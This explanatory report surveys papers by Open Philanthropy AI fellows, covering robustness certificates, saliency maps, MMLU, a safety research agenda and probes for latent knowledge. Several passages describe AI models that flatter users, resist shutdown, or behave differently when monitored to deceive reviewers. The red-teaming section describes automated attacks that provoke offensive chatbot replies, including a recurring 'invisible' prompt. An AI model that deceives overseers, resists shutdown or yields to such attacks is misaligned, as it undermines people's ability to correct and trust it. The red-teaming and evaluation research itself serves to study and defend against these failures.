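| Felix Berkenkamp | 2018 | ETH Zurich | Robots that learn safely | Exploring without unsafe actions (Oct 2019) | Reliability and society |
| Jon Gauthier | 2018 | MIT | How people acquire and understand language | Comparing language models with brain scans (Oct 2019) | General |
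| Michael Janner | 2018 | Berkeley | Flexible problem-solving | Planning with diffusion models (May 2022) | General |
| Noam Brown | 2018 | Carnegie Mellon | Strategy with hidden information | Six-player poker (Jul 2019) | General |
| Ruth Fong | 2018 | Oxford | Understanding neural networks | Finding the part of an image a model relies on (Oct 2019) | Reliability and society |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Oxford | Scaling up neural networks | Training large networks across several machines (Oct 2020) | General |
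| Andrew Ilyas | 2019 | MIT | Robust and reliable learning | Predicting a model's output from its training data (Feb 2022) | Reliability and society |
| Julius Adebayo | 2019 | MIT | Privacy, fairness and robustness | Testing whether explanations reveal errors (Nov 2020) | Reliability and society |
| Lydia Liu | 2019 | Berkeley | Reliable learning and its social effects | How people respond to algorithmic decisions (Oct 2019) | Reliability and society |
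| Max Simchowitz | 2019 | Berkeley | Learning in changing environments | Learning to control an unknown system (Jan 2020) | General |
| Pratyusha Kalluri | 2019 | Stanford | Conceptual reasoning in models | Values stated in machine learning papers (Jun 2021) | Reliability and society |
| Siddharth Karamcheti | 2019 | Stanford | Language for agents that work with people | Teaching robots from captioned video (Feb 2023) | General |
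| Smitha Milli | 2019 | Berkeley | Learning what people want | What Twitter shows users and what they value (May 2023) | Alignment |

### Why the date of a paper matters

Ilyas's best-known paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, is missing from the table. In it, he and five colleagues at MIT asked why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. They argued that photographs contain faint patterns that people can't see but that help predict what is in the picture. A model learns to use these patterns because they make it more accurate. An attacker can then fool the model by changing the patterns in ways a person wouldn't notice.

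To test this, they added the faint patterns of a cat to a picture of a dog, for example, and labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looked thoroughly mislabelled. But a new model trained on it recognized cats in unaltered photographs far better than chance, so the faint patterns must have carried real information.

The group posted the paper in early May 2019, the month of Ilyas's award, so it counts as work from before the fellowship, though it is the kind of research a funder interested in reliability would want to support.

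Raghunathan's main paper passes the cut-off because it went online in November 2018, six months after her award. But it appeared at NeurIPS 2018, which had a mid-May submission deadline, so she and her co-authors probably had most of their results by the time Open Philanthropy chose her.

### Proving that a classifier resists attack

Researchers usually test a new defence against adversarial examples with the attacks they know about, and other researchers often break it with new ones. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) mention a defence that was broken after five days. They wanted a proof, called a certificate, that would cover every attack of a given kind, including attacks nobody had invented.

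Suppose a model correctly assigns an image *x* to class *y*, and an attacker may change each pixel by up to *ε*. For each wrong class *k*, the quantity that matters is

worst(*k*) = the maximum, over all allowed changes *δ*, of score*k*(*x* + *δ*) − score*y*(*x* + *δ*)

If this is negative for every wrong class, the correct class always scores highest, so no allowed change to the image can make the model misclassify it.

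The exact maximum is very hard to compute for all but small networks, so Raghunathan and her co-authors calculated an upper bound on it. If the upper bound is negative, the maximum must be too, and the image gets a certificate. A positive bound is inconclusive, because the image may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose.

Much of the difficulty comes from the network's internal units, which typically take a number *x* and output *z* = max(*x*, 0). This rule is equivalent to three conditions: *z* ≥ 0, *z* ≥ *x* and *z*(*z* − *x*) = 0. The third makes *z* equal to either 0 or *x*, and the first two make it the larger one.

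These conditions contain products of unknowns, which make the problem hard to solve. The method replaces each product with a new unknown and puts all of them into one matrix. The new unknowns no longer have to equal the products they replaced. Instead, the matrix only has to be positive semidefinite, a constraint that standard software can handle. This gives the imaginary attacker more freedom than a real one has, so the result can overstate what an attacker could achieve but never understate it.

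An older method, linear programming, limits each unit separately. The matrix also tracks how the units vary together, which rules out many combinations that cannot occur in the real network. For networks with random weights, *m* hidden units and *d* inputs, the paper proves that the linear bound grows in proportion to *md*, while the matrix bound grows no faster than *m*√*d* + *d*√*m*.

They tried the method on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with *ε* = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a four-layer network that its developers had trained to withstand attacks, they proved that an attacker could cause errors on at most 18% of the images. A strong known attack caused errors on 9%, so the true worst case was between 9% and 18%. Linear programming could not certify any of the images for this network. On a two-layer network from Raghunathan's earlier research, the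 new method lowered the proven limit from 35% to 20%.

These guarantees are real, but they apply to small networks on an easy task. Each image took about 25 minutes on a four-core computer, so certifying 1,000 of them would take one such machine more than 17 days. The software also couldn't handle the larger networks normally used for images. The proof covers only small changes to pixel values, and Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledged that many real attacks involve changes anyone can see, such as a sticker on a sign.

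*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) proved that the method's bound is exact for networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions, but usually too pessimistic for networks with several. Other researchers have certified much larger networks by adding random noise to an image many times and taking the network's most common answer, though this guarantee holds only with high probability.

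The paper acknowledges an award from Open Philanthropy. Liang's lab also had a grant from Open Philanthropy, so the acknowledgment doesn't show whether the fellowship paid for any of the work. Raghunathan later became a professor at Carnegie Mellon.

### Finding out what a model looks at

Fong worked on explaining a model's individual answers. If a model labels a photograph "mousetrap", a researcher can blur most of the picture and check whether the label stays the same. Fong and her advisor, Andrea Vedaldi, had proposed a version of this method the year before her award, in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017). Their program searched for a mask showing which pixels to keep sharp. It balanced keeping the model's score high against keeping the mask small and its outline smooth. The resulting mask depended on how heavily each goal was weighted, and there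 was no principled way to choose the weights.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, got around this by fixing the area in advance. For each area *a*, such as 10% of the picture, they looked for

*m*ₐ = the smooth mask of area *a* that maximizes Φ(*m* ⊗ *x*)

Here *x* is the picture, *m* ⊗ *x* is the same picture blurred outside the mask, and Φ is the model's score for the correct class. They then chose the smallest mask area at which the blurred picture scored at least as high as the original. If the search worked properly, this region is the smallest part of the picture that the model needs to match its original score.

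In one example, the best 15% of a photograph of a porcupine scored higher than the whole photograph. In 98.45% of the test images, the score rose steadily as the visible area grew towards the chosen size, so the model was usually adding up evidence from different parts of the image.

The researchers compared their method with others using a test called the pointing game, in which a method scores a hit if the most important point it finds lies inside the named object. On one standard set of photographs and one network, their method scored 88.0%, against 86.6% for Grad-CAM, an older method that needs far less computation. Always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 69.6%. Grad-CAM did better on a harder set of photographs, and on both sets with a different network. The new method's main advantage is therefore ease of interpretation rather than accuracy.

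The pointing game is also an odd test of an explanation. A model might recognize boats by the water around them, and an accurate explanation would then highlight the water and fail the test.

Fong's paper acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support for her in particular, so the fellowship almost certainly helped pay for it. But she was continuing research she had begun before the award, and she did this project as a contractor at Facebook's AI lab.

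### Whether explanations help people find mistakes

Fong and her co-authors also ran a check that Adebayo had helped to invent in 2018, the year before he became a fellow. It involves scrambling a model's parameters and seeing whether the explanation changes. Fong's method passed, but some popular methods had produced much the same picture before and after scrambling, so they couldn't have been explaining what the model had learned.

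During his fellowship, Adebayo extended this idea to the more practical question of whether explanations can help someone find out what is wrong with a model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately built faulty models, then tested a range of methods that produce a heat map of the parts of an image that mattered to the model's answer.

To create one fault, they trained a model on pictures in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The model could then tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time from the backgrounds alone, so it had learned to use them. The heat maps generally revealed this.

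The methods were much worse at finding wrong labels. The researchers gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label and compared the heat maps for these pictures with those from a model trained on the correct labels. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so someone looking at a heat map would have little chance of noticing the error. One family of methods also gave the same result after the researchers reset the upper layers of the network.

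They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that identifies dog breeds. Participants saw the pictures, the model's answers and the heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the product for sale. The median rating for a sound model was 4 with two of the methods and 3 with the third. For the model that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most people noticed that the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended the model. Participants rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong.

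The study was small and covered only three ways of making heat maps, none of them Fong's. But unlike the pointing game, it tested whether explanations help with what a user would want them for. It is also a warning for the fellowship's funder, which hoped that supervisors could one day inspect what a system has learned, because a fault can be visible in an explanation without changing what people decide.

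Later work was less encouraging. In the experiment with backgrounds, the researchers knew what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), by Adebayo and his co-authors, found that the methods struggle when nobody already suspects the misleading clue. Other researchers adopted his approach of planting a known fault. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) used it to check whether new tests could identify the explanation methods most likely to reveal such a fault.

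Adebayo kept working on model errors after his PhD. While at the biotechnology company Genentech, he contributed to *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method to search for groups of mistakes with a common cause.

### Tracing an answer back to the training data

Ilyas's main paper after his award, *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022), also tries to explain a model's answers, but in terms of its training examples. It examines how the answer to a particular question would change if the model had learned from different data.

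The obvious way to find out is to remove some training examples, train the model again and look at the result. Nobody can do this for every possible subset, so the group did it for a large number of random subsets and fitted a simple formula to the results:

predicted margin = *θ*₀ + the sum of *θ*ᵢ over every training image *i* in the subset

The margin is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. Each weight *θ*ᵢ estimates how much including one training image raises or lowers the margin. For instance, one training photograph of a cat might raise the margin on a test image of a similar cat. Each test image has its own set of weights.

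They trained about four million models across two image datasets and several subset sizes. This was feasible only because each model was small and took about 17 seconds to train on one standard machine-learning chip. Even so, the 300,000 models behind the main results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, would take a week to train on a machine with eight such chips.

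On new random subsets, the formula's predictions had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the actual results, which is surprisingly high given how complicated training is. The group also used it for a harder task, predicting the effect of removing specific images that mattered to one answer. Those predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual results on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images.

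They also found that many correct answers are fragile. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing some 200 well-chosen training images out of 50,000 was enough to make the model answer incorrectly. (The paper gives the figure as under 200 in one place and 250 or fewer in another.) For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Mislabeling training images had an even stronger effect than removing them, and 35 wrong labels could flip the answer for half of the test images.

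This matters for reliability because a model's average accuracy doesn't show which of its answers depend on only a few examples. The weights can also reveal flaws in a test, since training images with very high weights are often near-copies of the test image. But no one could train a large language model hundreds of thousands of times. In 2023 Ilyas and four colleagues introduced TRAK, which makes similar estimates from a few trained models.

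The paper's stated aim is to understand how data shapes predictions, and it makes no claim about catastrophe or AI that pursues the wrong goal, so it counts as reliability and society work. A researcher worried about alignment could well use the method, though, for example to find out which documents led a chatbot to flatter its users.

### What users value

Of the fifteen biographies, only Milli's used the language of alignment. She wanted to build systems that were "more value-aligned", even though people don't always act in their own interest. Social media is a good place to study this because its systems learn from what people click on.

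In 2020 Milli and two colleagues posted a method for ranking content that counts clicks and other behaviour only as far as they are evidence of what users value. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted or took advantage of their impulses. Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting whether users would, for instance, reply to a post or spend at least two minutes on it.

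In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order without being told which list each came from. The second list matters because someone who chooses to follow angry accounts will have an angry feed whatever the algorithm does.

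The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24. After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents (0.17) and very slightly better about their own side (0.08). The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the striking results. One hypothesis, that the algorithm's choices would leave readers happier and less angry, failed because readers reported more of every emotion the survey covered.

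These differences alone don't prove that the algorithm serves its users badly, since they might enjoy angry tweets. So the researchers also asked participants whether they wanted more tweets like each one. Participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked. The team then built a third list from the tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more opinions the reader already agreed with.

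The researchers measured feelings immediately after each tweet, so the results don't show whether reading such tweets for months changes anyone's politics. Survey respondents may also give answers that make them look good. Bouchaud and colleagues audited Twitter at about the same time and also found that its algorithm favoured emotional content.

This is the only paper in the table that counts as alignment work, because it studies whether a system in use optimizes for what people want. It resembles the earlier video recommendation example of alignment. Someone who reserves "alignment" for much more capable AI would put the paper under reliability and society, leaving the two classes with no alignment paper in the table. Milli had also left Berkeley for Cornell Tech by then, so it is easier to credit the fellowship with the line of research than with this study.

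### What machine learning researchers value

Kalluri and Milli also studied the values of their own field. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), Dotan and Milli argued that social and political values help determine which kinds of model researchers adopt, using the rise of deep learning as their example. Researchers have to decide what counts as better before they can choose the best method on technical grounds.

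Kalluri tested a related idea in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, which she wrote with Abeba Birhane, Ravit Dotan and three others and which they posted in June 2021. According to a summary in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they read 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML and annotated the reasons researchers gave for thinking their work was good. One sentence could express several values, for example by saying that a method is both faster and more accurate.

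*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance was the most common value in the first version, appearing in 87% of the papers. Generalization, efficiency and novelty were also common. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a societal need, and 1% discussed possible harm. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), which includes the study, argues that even a value as technical as accuracy isn't politically neutral. For instance, someone has to decide which data a model should be accurate on, and that choice can favour some people over others.

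Highly cited papers aren't typical, and researchers may care about things they don't write down. Annotators can also disagree about which values a sentence expresses. A later project, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), used software to cover far more papers but analyzed only abstracts, which have even less room to discuss harm.

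If respected papers almost never discuss harm, a student who wants a career has good reason to write about performance, and the fellowship's stipend does little to change that.

Dotan worked with both fellows, the kind of connection Open Philanthropy hoped its gatherings would produce. But she and Milli were both at Berkeley and could easily have met without the fellowship.

### Poker and hidden information

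The most famous result from the first class was Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. The work had nothing to do with safety. Brown and his advisor announced it in 2019. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Brown was then finishing his PhD. He was also working for Facebook.

His earlier program, Libratus, played against one opponent. With two players, a program can aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in a fair two-player game will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm explain that this guarantee disappears with more players, so they simply tried to build a program that won.

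Pluribus first learned a rough overall strategy by playing against copies of itself, without data from human games. After each simulated hand, it calculated how much more or less it would have won with every other action. It added the difference to a running total, called regret, for that action and then chose actions with high regret more often. This training took eight days on one server, which would have cost about $144 to rent, whereas earlier programs that beat top humans at games had used huge amounts of computing power.

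During a real game, Pluribus improved on the rough strategy by looking ahead. Chess programs look a few moves ahead and estimate how good each possible position is, but this method fails when players have hidden information. For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors program assumes its opponent picks each option a third of the time. All three options then look equally good, so the program might as well always play rock. A real opponent would soon notice and always play paper.

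Brown and Sandholm solved this by letting every player choose among four ways of continuing after the point where the search stops. One was the rough strategy, and the others leaned towards folding, calling or raising. A predictable plan then scored poorly in the search because opponents could pick the response that punished it. Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it might hold before acting on its actual cards. Otherwise, it might have bet heavily only with good cards, which would have revealed that its hand was strong.

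In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days, each against five professionals from a group of 13. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes). Facebook AI said this would be about $5 a hand, or $1,000 an hour, if each chip were worth a dollar.

Luck affects poker so much that even 10,000 hands leave some doubt. The standard error was 25, so a conventional 95% range runs from about −1 to 97. The researchers used a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was winning and got a *p* value of 0.028. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won by 32 with a standard error of 15. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that Pluribus was better than these players, though the margin is uncertain. Its win rate was lower than those of the best two-player programs,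 according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*.

The paper lists funding from the National Science Foundation and the US Army Research Office and says that Facebook paid the players, but it doesn't mention Open Philanthropy. The fellowship may have covered some of Brown's living costs, but the project had other backers and continued the research that had made him a strong applicant. He later joined OpenAI, where he worked on models that reason at length before they answer.

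### The other fellows

Berkenkamp worked on robots that have to learn by trial and error without breaking anything. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), he and two colleagues described a method that can be added to an existing learning program. It lets the program try an action only if the action is very likely to be safe, and it tests uncertain actions only when they seem useful for the task. In *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019), Liu and her co-authors studied people who decide whether to get qualifications based partly on how an algorithm will judge them. Two groups can end up with very different levels of qualification even if they started with the same potential.

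The remaining papers are general machine learning work. In *Hamiltonian Descent Methods* (2018), Maddison used ideas from physics to design faster ways of minimizing a mathematical function. Simchowitz proved in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020) that simply adding random variation is about as good as any strategy for learning to control a linear system. In *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language* (2019), Gauthier compared what happens inside language models with brain scans of people reading sentences.

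Janner's *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022) adapted the technique behind many image generators to produce a whole plan of action by gradually removing noise. Karamcheti's *Language-Driven Representation Learning for Robotics* (2023) used captioned videos to help robots interpret what they see. These papers could eventually be useful for safety, as most good research in the field could, but that wasn't their purpose.

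### Aidan Gomez and Cohere

Gomez is the clearest case of a fellow whose main output was commercial AI. In 2019, the year of his award, he co-founded Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, and became its chief executive. He still published some research, including *Interlocking Backpropagation* (2020), a co-written paper on more efficient ways to train a network that is too large for one machine. But Cohere has had far more influence than any paper he wrote as a fellow.

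Open Philanthropy could see from his biography that he wanted to scale neural networks "towards trillions of parameters, and hundreds of tasks". He had also co-written *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. The biography also mentioned an ethical interest in the uses of machine learning and their risks, which may be how he met the criterion about long-term effects.

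The fellowship probably had very little to do with Cohere, though the company is about the best example available to critics who worry that the program speeds up AI. Someone with Gomez's record could easily attract investors, who went on to put hundreds of millions of dollars into the company. He would almost certainly have started it without his award, which was tiny by comparison and paid for PhD study rather than a business.

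The more likely downside is that Gomez took a place that another applicant might have used to move into safety research. On the other hand, someone who runs an AI company can do more about its safety than most researchers can, so it would have been valuable if the fellowship had made Gomez more concerned about catastrophic risks. There is little sign that it did. In 2023 he told the *Guardian* that such risks deserved study but that discussing them could distract politicians from more immediate harms.

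## The 2020 and 2021 classes and what they published

Open Philanthropy awarded fellowships to ten students in May 2020, the month OpenAI published GPT-3. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word, and it could do many tasks nobody had specifically trained it for. Open Philanthropy named five more fellows in 2021 (though it gave the number as four in its announcement). None of the fifteen biographies mentions language models, but five of the fifteen main papers in the table below are about them, compared with one from the two earlier classes.

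Alignment work also became more common. Three of the papers count as alignment, compared with one borderline case in the first two classes. Seven count as reliability and society work, and five as general machine learning.

The topics in the table come from the biographies on Open Philanthropy's pages for the two classes.

| Fellow | Class | University | Topic when chosen | A main paper after the award | Kind |
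|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Tamkin | 2020 | Stanford | Systems that learn without labels | Learning which changes to an input leave its meaning intact (Oct 2020) | General |
| Clare Lyle | 2020 | Oxford | Why models generalize | Why reinforcement learners lose the ability to learn (Apr 2022) | General |
| Cody Coleman | 2020 | Stanford | Cheaper machine learning | Finding rare training examples cheaply (Jun 2020) | General |
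| Dami Choi | 2020 | Toronto | Faster and more reliable training | Checking what data a developer trained a model on (Jul 2023) | Reliability and society |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2020 | Berkeley | Components of safe AI | An agenda for safety research (Sep 2021) | Alignment |
| Ethan Perez | 2020 | New York University | Answering questions that people cannot | Testing a chatbot with another language model (Feb 2022) | Reliability and society |
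| Frances Ding | 2020 | Berkeley | Reliability and social impact | New census data for fairness research (Aug 2021) | Reliability and society |
| Leqi Liu | 2020 | Carnegie Mellon | Inferring preferences from behaviour | Testing whether people's preferences stay fixed (Apr 2023) | Reliability and society |
| Peter Henderson | 2020 | Stanford | Robust decisions, law and policy | Using legal rules to filter training data (Jul 2022) | Reliability and society |
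| Stanislav Fort | 2020 | Stanford | The science of deep learning | Detecting unfamiliar inputs (Jun 2021) | Reliability and society |
| Collin Burns | 2021 | Berkeley | Trustworthy and aligned AI | Finding what a model treats as true (Dec 2022) | Alignment |
| Jared Quincy Davis | 2021 | Stanford | Learning in complex systems | Combining many calls to language models (Jul 2024) | General |
| Jesse Mu | 2021 | Stanford | Language as an aid to interpretability | Compressing instructions to a language model (Apr 2023) | General |
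| Meena Jagadeesan | 2021 | Berkeley | Economic and social effects of learning systems | How recommendation systems influence what creators make (Jun 2022) | Reliability and society |
| Tan Zhi-Xuan | 2021 | MIT | Inferring human goals and values | Alternatives to preferences as the target of alignment (Aug 2024) | Alignment |

For some fellows, the category depends on which paper is chosen. Hendrycks is best known for a test of general knowledge, which would count as general machine learning work. Perez's paper is about protecting users from harmful replies, so it falls under reliability and society, but much of his later published work is plainly about alignment.

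### A test of what language models know

In 2020, researchers were running out of tests for language models because models had reached roughly human level on two popular ones, GLUE and SuperGLUE, within about a year of each test's release. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues wanted questions that people have to study for, so they had students collect 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the American medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Other researchers soon called the test MMLU.

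A model taking the test gets up to five solved questions from the same subject, followed by a new question and the word "Answer:". The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability. With four choices, guessing scores 25%.

The three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than guessing, while the largest scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained on other sets of questions, scored 48.9%. Online workers without special knowledge scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real test-takers where they knew it and an educated guess otherwise.

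GPT-3's results were uneven. It scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and did better at college mathematics than at elementary mathematics. It could state the rule for the order of operations but gave 3 as the answer to (1 + 1) × 2. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points in some subjects.

It did especially badly on law and on judging moral scenarios. Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that future systems would need to do well at both to be aligned with human values. That may be necessary, but it isn't enough, because a system can know what people consider wrong and do it anyway. Hendrycks made this point a year later, using the example of sociopaths.

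The researchers doubted that larger models alone would solve the test. They had tried to improve a small model's score in professional law by training it on about 2,000 extra practice questions, and it reached 32.8%. Further training on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised the score to only 36.1%. Progress looked slow at first, and *UL2* (2022) reported 39.2% for a model with 20 billion parameters that was given no solved examples. But OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and the best models soon passed 90%.

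MMLU is now of little use for comparing leading models. Hendrycks and his co-authors had expected it to be an "enduring" goalpost, but it lasted about three years. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the questions have errors, so a difference of a point or two near the top means very little.

It is hard to tell whether MMLU made AI safer. It gave the public a simple way to see how quickly models were improving, but it also gave companies a score to compete on. Hendrycks and Burns also wrote a mathematics test together, and commercial model developers soon adopted both tests. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), the report on a model by the French company Mistral AI, cites them side by side.

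Hendrycks acknowledged support for MMLU from the Open Philanthropy fellowship and a National Science Foundation fellowship, and thanked Tamkin, a member of his class, for comments. Burns was still at Columbia University and became a fellow the following year.

### An agenda for safety research

Hendrycks's clearest contribution to alignment during his fellowship was *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a list of problems for other people to work on. He wrote it with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and his advisor Jacob Steinhardt. They wrote it for machine learning researchers who accepted that safety mattered but didn't know where to begin.

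They divided the subject into four parts. Robustness means withstanding attacks and unusual events. Monitoring means noticing misuse, errors and abilities that developers didn't expect. Alignment means giving systems goals that reflect human values and making sure they pursue them. Systemic safety means using machine learning to protect the world around AI, for instance by repairing insecure software.

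Their main argument for starting early came from engineering. According to a report for the US Department of Defense, early in a system's development engineers make about 75% of the decisions that matter most for its safety. Researchers also need time to find the flaws in a solution, even in mathematics, where a published proof of the four colour theorem stood for years before anyone noticed the error. Companies in a race may also cut corners, as in the agenda's example of Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months and killed 346 people.

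These comparisons are only partly convincing, because Boeing's engineers knew what kind of machine they were building, while nobody in 2021 knew how the first very powerful AI systems would work. The agenda partly addresses this problem by focusing on problems researchers could already study in existing models.

Research on adversarial examples mostly assumed that an attacker could make only tiny changes to an input, as Raghunathan's certificates did. But someone who writes malware has no reason to make it look almost identical to a harmless program. Hendrycks and colleagues criticized this assumption and wanted researchers to study visible attacks and attacks the defender hadn't anticipated, though they also encouraged further work on certificates.

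They also worried that a system could behave differently when it was being monitored. Volkswagen had designed cars to cheat emissions tests, and a model could learn to do something similar without malice, because deceiving its human reviewers earned it better ratings. They suggested planting hidden behaviour in models to test whether detection methods would find it, much as Adebayo had done with his deliberately faulty image classifiers. They also recommended looking for models that contradict themselves, since such a model can't be stating only what it believes. Burns later built a method on a related idea.

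The agenda defines safety research broadly enough to include making a weather forecast's probabilities accurate. A researcher can therefore join the field easily, even without changing what they work on. The agenda contains no experiments, so its value depends on what others did with it.

Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists Hendrycks as executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. In 2023 the center published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

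### Testing one language model with another

Before a company releases a chatbot, it usually pays people to try to provoke harmful replies, a practice called red teaming. These testers are slow and expensive, and they miss things. Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse, but had to withdraw it in 2016 after users got it to post racist and sexual messages.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had a language model write the test questions. Perez did this research with a team at DeepMind while he was a student at New York University. The procedure has three steps:

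1. A language model writes a large number of questions.
2. The chatbot answers them.
3. A classifier, which is a smaller model trained to recognize offensive text, picks out the bad replies.

The chatbot was a version of DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, and the same underlying model wrote the questions. In the simplest experiment, the researchers gave the model the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue until they had half a million questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%), although only 2.3% of the questions were offensive themselves.

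Perez and colleagues then tried to get the model to write harder questions, either by showing it examples that had already worked or by using reinforcement learning to reward each question that provoked an offensive reply. The most aggressive version provoked one more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked very well. A developer who fixed that one weakness would have dealt with most of what this version had found. Penalizing the model for moving too far from its original way of writing made the questions more varied, but a smaller share of them succeeded.

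They compared the results with 2,598 questions that paid workers had written to provoke another chatbot. One of the reinforcement learning versions was about as good as the workers at producing difficult and varied questions. The workers' questions were more often offensive themselves (36%, against at most 19% for the reinforcement learning versions), so the two approaches probably find different problems.

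The team also used the method to look for other kinds of harm. The chatbot repeated private information from its training data and gave out real people's phone numbers as its own. It was also ruder about some groups of people than others. In longer conversations, one offensive reply made another more likely.

The method can find failures, but it can't show that there are none. If half a million questions had produced no offensive replies, the true failure rate would very probably be below 3 in 500,000, or 0.0006%, by a common statistical rule. But this would apply only to questions like the ones the model writes and to harm that the classifier detects. A determined attacker doesn't choose questions at random, and the two models may miss the same kinds of harm. Perez and his co-authors warned about biases in both models and recommended the method as an addition to human testing.

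Human testing continued. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which Perez co-authored, released 38,961 attacks on models built by the AI company Anthropic. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other kinds did not. Automated testing has also spread. *RedPhys* (2026), which presents a red-teaming platform for models and agents that deal with the physical world, cites Perez's paper.

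Perez had by then applied the same technique to alignment. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), he and his colleagues at Anthropic had a language model write tests for traits such as flattery and a wish to avoid being shut down. They found that larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's opinions. This work was closer to the interest described in his 2020 biography in developing ways to answer questions that people cannot answer, and so cannot supervise directly.

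### Finding what a model treats as true

Burns worked on the related problem of language models that make false statements for reasons other than a lack of information. A model trained to imitate people may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings may give answers that only look right to the raters. More capable models may be asked questions whose answers no rater can check.

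In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to examine a model's internal computations instead of relying on its answers. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. If some pattern in these numbers tracks whether a statement is true, a researcher could read it directly. The method had to find this pattern without using statements that people had already labelled true or false, because it had to work where nobody knew the labels.

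Burns and his co-authors relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They ran both versions through the model and recorded the activations. They then subtracted the average activations for all the "Yes" versions from those for each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the method couldn't simply detect the last word.

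They then trained a probe, a small formula that turns activations into a probability that the text is true. Call the probability for the "Yes" version *p*⁺ and the one for the "No" version *p*⁻. Training adjusts the probe, without changing the language model, to make this loss as small as possible across all the questions:

loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term, on the right, penalizes a probe unless at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. Here are four possible results for the question about cats:

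| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
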